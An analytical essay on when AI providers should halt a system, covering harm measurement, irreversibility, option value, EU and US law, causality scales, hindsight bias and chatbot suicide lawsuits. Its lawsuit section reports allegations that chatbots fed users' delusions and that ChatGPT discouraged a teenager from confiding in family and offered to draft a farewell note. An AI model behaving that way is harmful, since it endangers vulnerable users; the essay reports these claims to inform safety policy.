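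The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An on-call engineer can't check for that until someone has listed the obligations, decided what infringes each one, and found a sign of it in data the company has. "Serious harm to a person's health" is nearly as hard to check for if the developer never learns what happened to its users. Companies therefore have to set their own thresholds or wait until the harm is undeniable.

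A precise threshold can still miss widespread harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That test is easy to apply, but millions of degrading images would not meet it.

The remedy is to agree in advance on a measurable proxy for the legal term. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest first testing definitions on real types of incident, to find the ones that sound clear but can't be used in practice.

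The Grok case suggests that an outside group can measure a harmful pattern in a system's outputs within days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. The group published this on 5 January, four days after the last image in its sample. Its follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, after X added safeguards.

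The measure was still an imperfect stand-in for abuse, because people in swimwear may have consented to the picture and abusive images can show people fully dressed. Conger and colleagues found that after the new limits, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The measure also covered only what Grok posted on X, while its app and website were producing far more explicit material.

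### Harm without a beginning

The flood of Grok images at least had a start date. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a continuing, low-level harm across many people that no single event sets off. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots, for which they rely on figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign, October 2025 | Share of weekly users |
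|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the first two shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, so the true share for the conditions they name is at least twice as high. The figures are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems.

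A halting rule designed for events handles this badly. If the rule requires a distinct incident, it may never trigger. If it requires only that the harm exists, it triggers on the first day and stays triggered, as happens at step 6 of the framework for any chatbot used around the world.

Gomez and colleagues instead recommend tolerance-based monitoring, which raises an alarm when a measure changes abnormally. Banks lose some money to fraud every day, so they compare their losses with a baseline and act when they leave the expected range. To do the same for chatbots, companies would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, and only then set the limits.

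An alarm on output volume would easily have caught Grok, which went from producing about 35,000 images a day to 490,000. Somebody could have noticed that fourteenfold increase without judging any of the images.

In October 2025, 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was the same in April, when ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users, the number of people affected rose from 350,000 to 560,000 in six months because the user base grew. An alarm therefore has to track the number of people affected as well as the rate.

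Slow deterioration can also escape notice. If the baseline is always last month's level, a rate that climbs 2% a month never looks abnormal, yet it doubles in three years. Anthropic researchers who studied 1.5 million Claude conversations found a gradual rise, between late 2024 and late 2025, in moderate and severe cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A fixed baseline would reveal such a trend if the measurement method stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in method matter a great deal when the signs are so rare.

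### Can a baseline excuse the harm?

Measuring harm against a baseline risks making a steady level of grave harm acceptable. If 560,000 people a week is normal and the alarm is set 25% higher, nothing happens until the number reaches 700,000. Gomez and colleagues recognise this danger, observing that developers already seem to treat their published rates as tolerable and that each company is in effect choosing its own baseline. They argue that an alarm that is always on would be no better, because nobody could tell when things were getting worse.

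That is a good argument for an alarm on change, but it does not justify the starting level. Another financial rule that Gomez and colleagues cite comes closer. The Bank of England requires firms to set, for each important service, the point at which disruption becomes intolerable. This ceiling applies even if the disruption has been steady. A halting condition can include both a ceiling and an alarm on change. For sexual images of children the ceiling should be zero, since the law forbids them in any quantity. For most other harms somebody has to choose a number. Gomez and colleagues want clinicians, developers and policymakers to work out the standards together, but they do not propose any numbers themselves.

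It makes more sense to limit how often ChatGPT responds badly to distressed users, which OpenAI can control, than to limit the number of distressed users. Many of them would be distressed without ChatGPT, and some may find it helpful. OpenAI already tracks bad responses, and estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. The measure is rough, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also published the improvement without the underlying rate in real conversations, so outsiders could not tell whether a given limit had been crossed.

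## What makes a harm to a person irreversible?

How strict a limit on ChatGPT's bad responses should be depends partly on whether the people they hurt can recover. Laws and company policies often call for extra caution when harm is "irreversible", but the word is ambiguous. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get those hours back. In another sense hardly any loss is irreversible, since courts award money for broken legs, ruined reputations and even deaths. A halting condition would stop every system under the first meaning and almost none under the second.

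Researchers who rely on the idea of irreversibility seldom define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened 996 articles for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found 91 that made substantial use of either concept, about three-quarters of which gave no definition. Some researchers call a change irreversible when nothing could ever undo it, as with an extinct species. Others mean only that nobody can undo it within a period that matters to people. For a single person, that period is at most the rest of their life and usually much less, so a treatment that arrives in 60 years would be too late to help a 50-year-old.

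### Three usable senses

The philosopher Neil Manson, in *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility" and asks whether each purely describes the world or also contains a value judgement. The same question arises for harm to people. It is a biological fact that a severed finger will not grow back, but deciding whether €50,000 makes up for the loss requires a value judgement.

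For deciding when to halt a system, three senses are useful:

- Nobody can restore the earlier state (physical irreversibility).
- Somebody could restore it, but only at great cost or too late to help (practical irreversibility).
- Money cannot replace what the person lost, even if a court awards some (irreversibility by compensation).

The second sense is a matter of degree. As Sunstein observes, people can often return damaged land to its original state, so the question is how much that would cost. The third sense rests on incommensurability, the idea that some goods differ in kind from money. Someone who thinks a friendship is equivalent to a certain sum has misunderstood friendship. That doesn't make friendships infinitely valuable, and people trade such goods against others all the time. Parents, for example, take some precautions to protect their children and skip others.

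A halting condition has to depend on how serious a harm is as well as whether it is permanent, because permanence alone does not justify stopping a system. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but too minor to call for special protection.

### Five harms compared

Suppose AI systems injure five people:

- A hospital's triage software ranks a patient as low risk, and she dies in the waiting room.
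- Police arrest a man because of a false facial-recognition match and hold him for two days.
- An AI agent with access to a woman's files sends an intimate photo to everyone in her address book.
- A benefits algorithm demands €900 that a man doesn't owe. He pays, and gets the money back with interest six months later.
- A chatbot encourages a user's delusions, and he is still too ill to work three years later.

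| Harm | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | In time, and at a bearable cost? | Can money replace the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | No | No | Not for the person who died |
| Wrongful arrest | His freedom, but not the two days | Usually, unless he has lost his job | Partly |
| Leaked intimate image | No, because people have seen it | Rarely | Poorly |
| False debt, later refunded | Yes | It depends what he went without | Mostly |
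| Lasting psychological injury | Perhaps | Treatment may be slow and may fail | Poorly |

The three senses give the same result only for the death. They differ most on the false debt, which looks like the mildest case. The man got his money back, so the harm is over in the first and third senses. But if he missed his rent and lost his flat during those six months, the refund did not get him his flat back.

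Whether a harm is irreversible depends largely on how it is described. Sunstein points out that any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. The refund reversed "a debt of €900", but nothing can reverse "six months without €900". A provider that wants to keep its system running will naturally prefer the first description, and its incident report may truthfully say that all customers received refunds. The halting condition therefore has to specify in advance whether what happened to people while they waited counts as part of the harm.

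A harm can also become irreversible while people are still deciding what to do, as with the leaked photo. While the agent's message is still queued, the woman can cancel it. If one friend has received it but not opened it, deletion might still work. An hour later, some of her contacts may have made copies, and even if a court orders everyone to delete them, she can't know that they all did. A one-hour deadline in a halting condition might therefore be too late for a leaked photo, even if it is more than enough time to correct a wrong bill.

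Nobody knows at first which row of the table a psychological injury belongs in, because many people recover from a mental health crisis but some don't. Doctors can grade the damage later, and it is also hard to prove that a chatbot caused it. A provider that waits for either the grading or the proof will have kept the system running for years.

### The same harm, different victims

A person's age can make a harm more or less permanent. A leaked image may follow a 15-year-old through every school, job and relationship to come, while a 75-year-old has fewer of those ahead. Lost savings are often harder to recover from in old age. A 25-year-old has 40 years to replace them, but an 80-year-old can't earn them again and may die before a refund arrives.

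A person's resources matter most for the second sense. A false demand for €900 irritates someone with €20,000 in the bank, but for someone with €50 it may lead to eviction, a payday loan or a missed course of medicine. Each of these can cause further losses that no one connects with the original error.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the escalation study discussed earlier, notes that a chatbot that reinforces delusional thinking poses a different risk to a user who already has psychosis. It adds that AI companies already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental health risk, but that nobody uses these classifications to rate an incident's severity. The same information could help to judge how likely a victim is to recover.

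The victim's own view is harder to use. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if the available remedies are not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. If two women's photos leak in the same way, one may be furious for a week while the other gives up her job and moves to another city. It would be odd to tell either of them that she is mistaken about what she lost.

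But the victim's view can't be the only test, because a provider has to write its rule before there are any victims to ask, and because some injuries damage the judgement the test relies on. For example, the user whose delusions the chatbot encouraged may insist that the chatbot is the only one who understands him.

A provider can partly solve this by considering groups of users instead of a typical user. Suppose the electricity supplier's chatbot wrongly demands €900 from 200 customers a week, and one customer in 50 has so little money that they would lose their home if they paid. (These numbers are invented.) Then about four people a week face a harm that no refund will undo. The supplier should set its limit with those four in mind, even though a refund would fix the problem for the other 196.

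Nearly every error may be irreversible for somebody, so a rule that ignored how often this happens would halt everything. One ruined customer in 50 is a strong reason to stop, much stronger than one in 50 million.

### Why irreversibility justifies stopping earlier

The best-known argument for delaying an irreversible choice comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In their 1974 paper, as Sunstein recounts it, officials must either preserve a redwood forest or let a company cut it down, without yet knowing how much either choice is worth. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still have it cut down next year, when they know more, but if it is cut down now, better information will come too late. It is therefore worth giving something up to wait. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry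 showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

The argument depends on three conditions, which Fisher later spelled out: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of learning more, and at least one choice that can't be reversed. All three often hold when a provider suspects a fault in a running system.

Suppose that running the system for another month yields a benefit of 10, in whatever unit the provider uses. The system has a 10% chance of having a fault that will seriously hurt someone during that month. If the harm is permanent, the loss is 150. If the victim can recover, the loss is 60, including treatment and the victim's suffering before recovery. Pausing for a month gives up the benefit but reveals whether the fault exists, in time to fix it.

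| | Permanent harm | Repairable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 − (10% × 150) = −5 | 10 − (10% × 60) = +4 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

The provider should pause in the first case and continue in the second, although the evidence of a fault is equally strong in both. Stopping earlier for the permanent harm means acting on a weaker suspicion, because pausing becomes the better choice once the chance of a fault exceeds 10/150, or about 7%, compared with 10/60, or about 17%, for the repairable harm.

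So far the permanent harm counts only as a larger loss. To see the value of learning, suppose the system would otherwise run for a year, and that any fault would cause its one permanent injury in the first month. Running all year is worth 120 − 15, or 105, and withdrawing the system for good is worth nothing. A manager who compares only these two options will confidently keep it running. But pausing for a month, fixing any fault and then running for 11 months is worth 110, more than either option.

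If nobody investigates during the pause, the danger is still there at the restart, and the year is worth 110 − 15, or 95, which is worse than never having paused. A provider that switches a system off until the complaints die down, then restarts it unchanged, takes the loss from pausing without using the time to find out whether restarting is safe.

The example adds everyone's gains and losses together, but the provider earns the 10 and somebody else suffers the 150. If the provider expects to pay only 60 in compensation for a permanent injury, it will expect a net gain of 4 and carry on. Low compensation for permanent harm can therefore remove the provider's incentive to be cautious, which is another reason not to let it decide alone.

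Continuing can also make a later halt less likely, as the executives' attachment to failing products suggested. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that when officials start a project without first studying its environmental effects, the damage begins before anyone cuts down a tree, because people are reluctant to tear down what they have built. Sunstein endorses this argument.

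The usual advice to preserve flexibility has exceptions. Sunstein notes that people sometimes gain by giving up a choice, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens. A halting condition binds a provider in the same way.

### When the halt does the permanent damage

The main objection to this is that stopping can also cause irreversible harm. In Sunstein's example, cutting fossil fuel use to limit climate change may lead to more nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. Money spent on cleaner factories also can't be recovered, so some economists have argued that uncertainty is a reason to spend less on cutting emissions. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders.

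Suspending a useful AI system can cause irreversible harm. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women when they used AI software. If a clinic that screens 5,000 women a month suspended similar software, it might find about five fewer cancers that month. Some of the women whose cancers were missed would be no worse off with a later diagnosis, but for others the delay could be fatal.

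In the example above, suppose the pause itself has a 5% chance of causing a permanent harm valued at −150. Pausing then has an expected value of −7.5, so continuing, at −5, becomes the better choice again.

The objection is right, so whoever decides has to estimate the permanent losses on both sides, but it doesn't bring back a general preference for carrying on. American courts have long made this comparison. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable and that they should stop the project, unless stopping it would also do irreparable harm. In one type of case, blocking a logging road would have kept crews from removing diseased trees, and the infection would have spread through the forest.

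A provider can also reduce the losses from a halt by preparing for it. The clinic could keep enough radiologists available to read every mammogram twice, as they did before the software arrived. That costs money every month, even when nothing goes wrong, but it makes a halt much less dangerous.

### Irreparable harm in the courts

Judges have long experience deciding, under time pressure, whether a future harm would be permanent. They do this when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the court can hear the full case. In the United States, the person asking must show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

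The legal idea is closest to the third sense, since it turns mainly on whether a later award of money would be an adequate remedy. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court held that losing income temporarily and later recovering it does not usually count as irreparable. By that standard, the man with the false debt would probably fail unless he could show he was about to lose his home. But the courts mix the senses. In a 1987 case about oil exploration in Alaska, the Supreme Court described environmental injury as something money can seldom remedy and as "often permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". Sunstein notes that the Court never explained why money was inadequate.

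The leading modern case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), concerned a halting condition. A lower court had ordered the US Navy to switch off its sonar during training off southern California whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards (about two kilometres). The Supreme Court lifted that requirement, holding that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any irreparable harm to the animals.

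On this test, the provider in the worked example would not have to stop, because a permanent harm with a 10% chance of happening is possible but not likely. The arithmetic still favours a pause. Courts have a good reason to require that harm be likely, because an injunction forces someone to stop before anyone has proved that they broke the law. That reason doesn't apply when a company pauses its own product, so it would be a mistake to copy the legal threshold into a halting condition along with the legal term.

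### What AI rules mean by it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a related word, "irremediable". OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if, among other conditions, the harm would be severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The term "irremediable" is meant to help OpenAI choose which dangers to study, such as biological weapons, not to judge whether one user's injury is permanent. The harm to each of the five victims above would fall far below the required scale.

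The EU AI Act does protect individuals, but it asks about irreversibility in an unexpected place. Its definition of a "serious incident", which providers of high-risk systems must report, covers four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
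- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) requires irreversibility only for harm to infrastructure. Its examples include damage that requires rebuilding, contaminated soil or water, a power substation that would take years to replace, and patient records that nobody can reliably restore. For property, the guidance considers whether an owner can return it to its former state, and for the environment it lists reversibility as one factor. For health, it mentions permanence only to say that an impairment may be "temporary or permanent".

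This helps victims, because a provider must report an injury even if nobody has proved that it will last. But the guidance also gives a permanent injury no more urgency than a temporary one. The deadlines are stranger still, since a provider has at most two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but up to ten days to report a death and fifteen to report a permanent injury.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. If it stays as it is, single cases will often fall outside the definition, because a breach of fundamental rights counts only when it is significant and on a large scale. Assuming that each of the five systems is high-risk, the legal tests would probably treat one victim as follows:

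| Harm to one person | Irreparable under US injunction law? | A serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongful arrest | Usually | Probably not, unless it is part of a pattern |
| Leaked intimate image | Usually | Probably not, unless serious illness follows |
| False debt, later refunded | Usually not | Probably not |
| Lasting psychological injury | Sometimes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |

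Under the guidance, a provider that doesn't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway and complete it later. This instruction is worth copying because without it, providers could use uncertainty as an excuse not to report.

Gomez and colleagues come closest to making irreversibility a separate test. They found that health, cybersecurity and finance already use it to decide when to escalate an incident, but that no AI framework had made it a criterion of its own. Their criterion has four layers, which an assessor checks in order: containment, restoring control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society.

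These four layers suit a cyberattack, after which people want to know whether the attack is still spreading, who controls the machines, whether the data is back and whether public life has returned to normal. None of the layers concerns an individual. Suppose the provider of the chatbot that encouraged delusions withdraws it within an hour, regains full control, restores the previous version and reassures the public. The incident would then count as resolved on all four layers, even if the user was still too ill to work.

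A halting condition needs to define irreversible harm by its effect on the victim. It could count a serious harm as irreversible if the person is unlikely to return to roughly their earlier position within a stated time, such as six months, with the help actually available to them. Money would count as help only where it can replace what they lost. Doubtful cases would count as irreversible until someone showed otherwise. Under this definition, the supplier's €12 overcharges are reversible if it refunds them on the next bill. If a billing error cuts off the power to a patient's breathing machine, the patient may die or be permanently injured even if the supplier reconnects the power in ten minutes.

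## How is irreversible harm judged after the event?

Judging irreversible harm after the event requires four findings: that the harm occurred, that the system contributed to it, that it is permanent, and that it was foreseeable when somebody decided to keep the system running. Different people usually make these findings, often years apart.

Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026 after coming off her anti-seizure drug. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT drew up the schedule for stopping the drug, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. A medical examiner determined that she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which settled the first and third findings. The other two are open because no court has ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed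 to her death or whether OpenAI should have foreseen such a death.

When a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, a hospital can diagnose him within days, and the transcript may soon suggest what the chatbot contributed. Doctors may still need a year or more to say whether he will recover.

### How bad was the harm?

Medicine grades the severity of a harm separately from its cause. In a drug trial, an event is serious if the patient dies, is in danger of dying at the time, has to go into hospital or stay there longer, has a persistent or significant disability, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Birth defects also count. Researchers have to report these events even if they doubt the drug caused them, and they don't have to wait to see whether the damage lasts.

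It makes sense for halting conditions, too, to include damage that doctors prevented. If an ambulance crew saves someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice, the chatbot is no safer than if the crew had arrived too late.

For medication errors, many hospitals use an index from an American body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP):

| Category | What happened |
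|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could have led to an error |
| B, C, D | An error without harm, though in D the patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure |
| E, F | Temporary harm, in F with a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | Treatment needed to keep the patient alive |
| I | Death |

The index separates temporary from permanent harm but doesn't rank cases purely by permanence. A patient whose heart stops and who then recovers fully is in category H, above someone with permanent nerve damage in G. A case's category can also change over time. The user with delusions would be in F while he is in hospital and might be in G three years later.

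*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider, 2007) measured how consistently people apply the index. It found a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61, which is reasonable but leaves many disputed cases.

### Did the system contribute?

The World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala (WHO-UMC) sort suspected drug reactions into categories that run from "certain" to "unlikely". A reaction is "possible" if the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also explain it. To be "certain", a reaction must have no other explanation, and it should also fade in a plausible way when the patient stops the drug. Cases that still lack important data go into a separate "conditional" category.

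The Naranjo scale turns the same reasoning into ten scored questions. They include whether the reaction followed the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they started again, and whether something else could have caused it. A total of 9 or more out of 13 means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable" and 1 to 4 "possible".

Assessors are much more consistent when they answer fixed questions. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981), two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 suspected reactions. Using only the category names, pairs of assessors agreed with kappas of 0.21 to 0.40. When they judged the same cases again with the questions, the kappas rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. Assessors who follow the same scoring rules can still agree on a wrong answer.

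The scale was made for drugs and would work poorly if copied for chatbots. After a suicide, nobody can check whether the person improves without the chatbot or gets worse when they return to it. There is also no placebo to compare it with and no toxic level to measure in the blood. These four checks are worth five points, so the death can score at most 8 and can never be rated "definite". If the person had also been depressed before, that alternative explanation removes three more points, leaving at most 5. A halting condition that required a "definite" rating would therefore never trigger for a suicide, even though death is the gravest harm.

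But timing alone is weak evidence for a product this popular. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. A rule therefore needs more evidence than a death after chatbot use, such as a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged suicide or a comparison showing more deaths than expected.

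The wording of the question also changes the answer. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had physicians review 111 deaths in American hospitals. The reviewers rated 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable by better care. When also asked about prognosis, they estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with better care. They also agreed poorly with each other.

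Large clinical trials often give such judgements to an adjudication committee, specialists who decide from the medical records whether, say, a patient really had a stroke. They aren't told which treatment the patient received, so their hopes for the drug can't influence them. This may help less than it seems. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues (2016) compared committees' verdicts with those of the local doctors in 47 trials with about 275,000 patients, and found that the estimated treatment effect was the same on average whichever verdicts were used (*Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates*).

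For AI, blinding could work for some of the findings. A psychiatrist could judge how ill someone is, and whether the illness is likely to last, from records with every mention of the chatbot removed. Reviewers judging the chatbot's contribution to the illness would need to see the transcript, because it is the main evidence, but they could review it without knowing which company's model produced it or whether the user was later harmed.

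### Permanence takes too long to establish

Doctors who rate permanent injuries for compensation wait until the condition has stabilised. The American Medical Association's guides call this stage "maximum medical improvement" and define it as the point when the condition is unlikely to change substantially over the next year, with or without treatment. If a doctor rates a brain injury in its second month, the patient may be paid for a disability that later disappears, or denied money for one that gets worse.

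Waiting until doctors can judge whether harm is permanent works well for setting compensation, but it is far too slow for deciding when to stop a system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faulty update makes a chatbot cause 100 cases of psychosis a week, that a quarter of them will prove permanent, and that doctors can rate each case after a year. By the time the first ratings arrive, the chatbot will have harmed 5,200 people, about 1,300 of them permanently.

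Companies have sometimes restricted their systems before a court decided whether those systems had caused harm. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, faced a series of lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In autumn 2025 it said it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No court had decided whether the chatbots had harmed anyone, and Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company mentioned only "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology. The restriction still came more than a year and a half after the first of the deaths in those lawsuits.

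### Judging a decision when you know how it ended

Foreseeability is the finding most easily distorted, because reviewers already know what happened. Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Outcome bias is the related habit of judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether knowing the outcome affects judgments of negligence. Of the participants asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, 24% said it should. Among others who read the same information but also learned that the city had not paid and that the flood had come, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

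Professionals' judgments of care also depend on whether the harm was permanent. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary.

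This experiment closely resembles the problem here. It suggests that reviewers who know a harm is permanent will also be more likely to say that the provider should have stopped, even though this gives them no new information about what the provider knew. The same bias will tend to make reviewers think a provider made a sound decision when it ignored a serious warning and nobody happened to get hurt.

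Warning reviewers about hindsight bias doesn't help much, so the remedy has to change what they do or see. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the hindsight bias*, gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Those who had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis, including the wrong ones, were less likely to overstate how obvious the right one had been. Reviewers of a halting decision could similarly be required to write down why a competent person might have kept the system running.

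Records made at the time also help because people misremember what they expected once they know what happened. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes were. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes that occurred (*"I knew it would happen"*, 1975). So a manager who sincerely remembers being worried about an update may not have been, and a dated note is better evidence than the manager's memory or a reviewer's impression.

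A note written at the time of the decision should record the available evidence, the estimated chance of serious harm, the alternatives considered and any objections. An outside reviewer could then use that file to make their own estimate before learning the outcome. To make the outcome harder to guess, the company could mix in files about decisions that ended well. None of this has a proven effect on halting decisions. A company that expects a lawsuit may also write as little as possible, so a missing record should count against it.

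### The chatbot lawsuits

Plaintiffs are now asking American courts to make all four findings about deaths by suicide after chatbot use. In the earliest prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died that February, aged 14, after ten months of increasingly intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

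The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the plaintiff's claims and that the app was not a "product" under product liability law. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

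In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage of a case. It did not find that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. One of the allegations shows how difficult that finding would have been. Before Sewell died, his parents allegedly took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and thought that social media was to blame. Although the therapist could question Sewell while he was alive, the therapist didn't know that he was using Character.AI, which was the most important piece of evidence.

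The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with four similar cases, and did not immediately disclose the terms, so no court will decide what the chatbot contributed. Character.AI entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Anyone whose injury is only now becoming clear may find it harder to get compensation, so slow findings can make a harm less reversible.

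The other leading case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents' amended complaint (Edelson PC, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*) contains seven claims. In four of them, they allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a "survival action" for what Adam himself could have claimed. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

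OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its main arguments, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), are that Adam told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he said people he had asked for help ignored him. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also blames his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm.

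Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a real alternative explanation, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed. Under California law, a substantial factor in a harm can be a cause even if it wasn't the only one. The hundred referrals are hard to weigh without the thousands of other messages. The family alleges that in some of those, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his relatives see how ill he was and offered to draft a farewell note. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI replies that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. The misuse argument is about who should pay, and it hardly matters for a halting condition, because a provider that knows teenagers will break a rule has to plan for it.

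On foreseeability, the complaint mixes evidence of how the model behaved with evidence of what OpenAI knew, and the two deserve different weight. It cites a test in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when each test was a single question, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after Adam died. Unless OpenAI had similar results earlier, the figure shows how the model behaved in April but not what the company knew then.

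The complaint's other evidence predates Adam's death. It alleges that OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm in May 2024 and loosened its rules again in February 2025. By March, it says, OpenAI's systems had logged Adam using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, with mental health themes in two-thirds of his conversations. Yet on the day he died, the automatic moderation system rated the self-harm risk of his last, plainly alarming photo at 0%. If these allegations are true, the company had warning signs on its computers, but perhaps no person had read them. A court may hesitate to call that knowledge, but a halting condition can use the log as a trigger whether or not anyone has read it.

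One incident can also require more than one finding about cause. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Both estates sued, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to throw out one of the two cases. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide.

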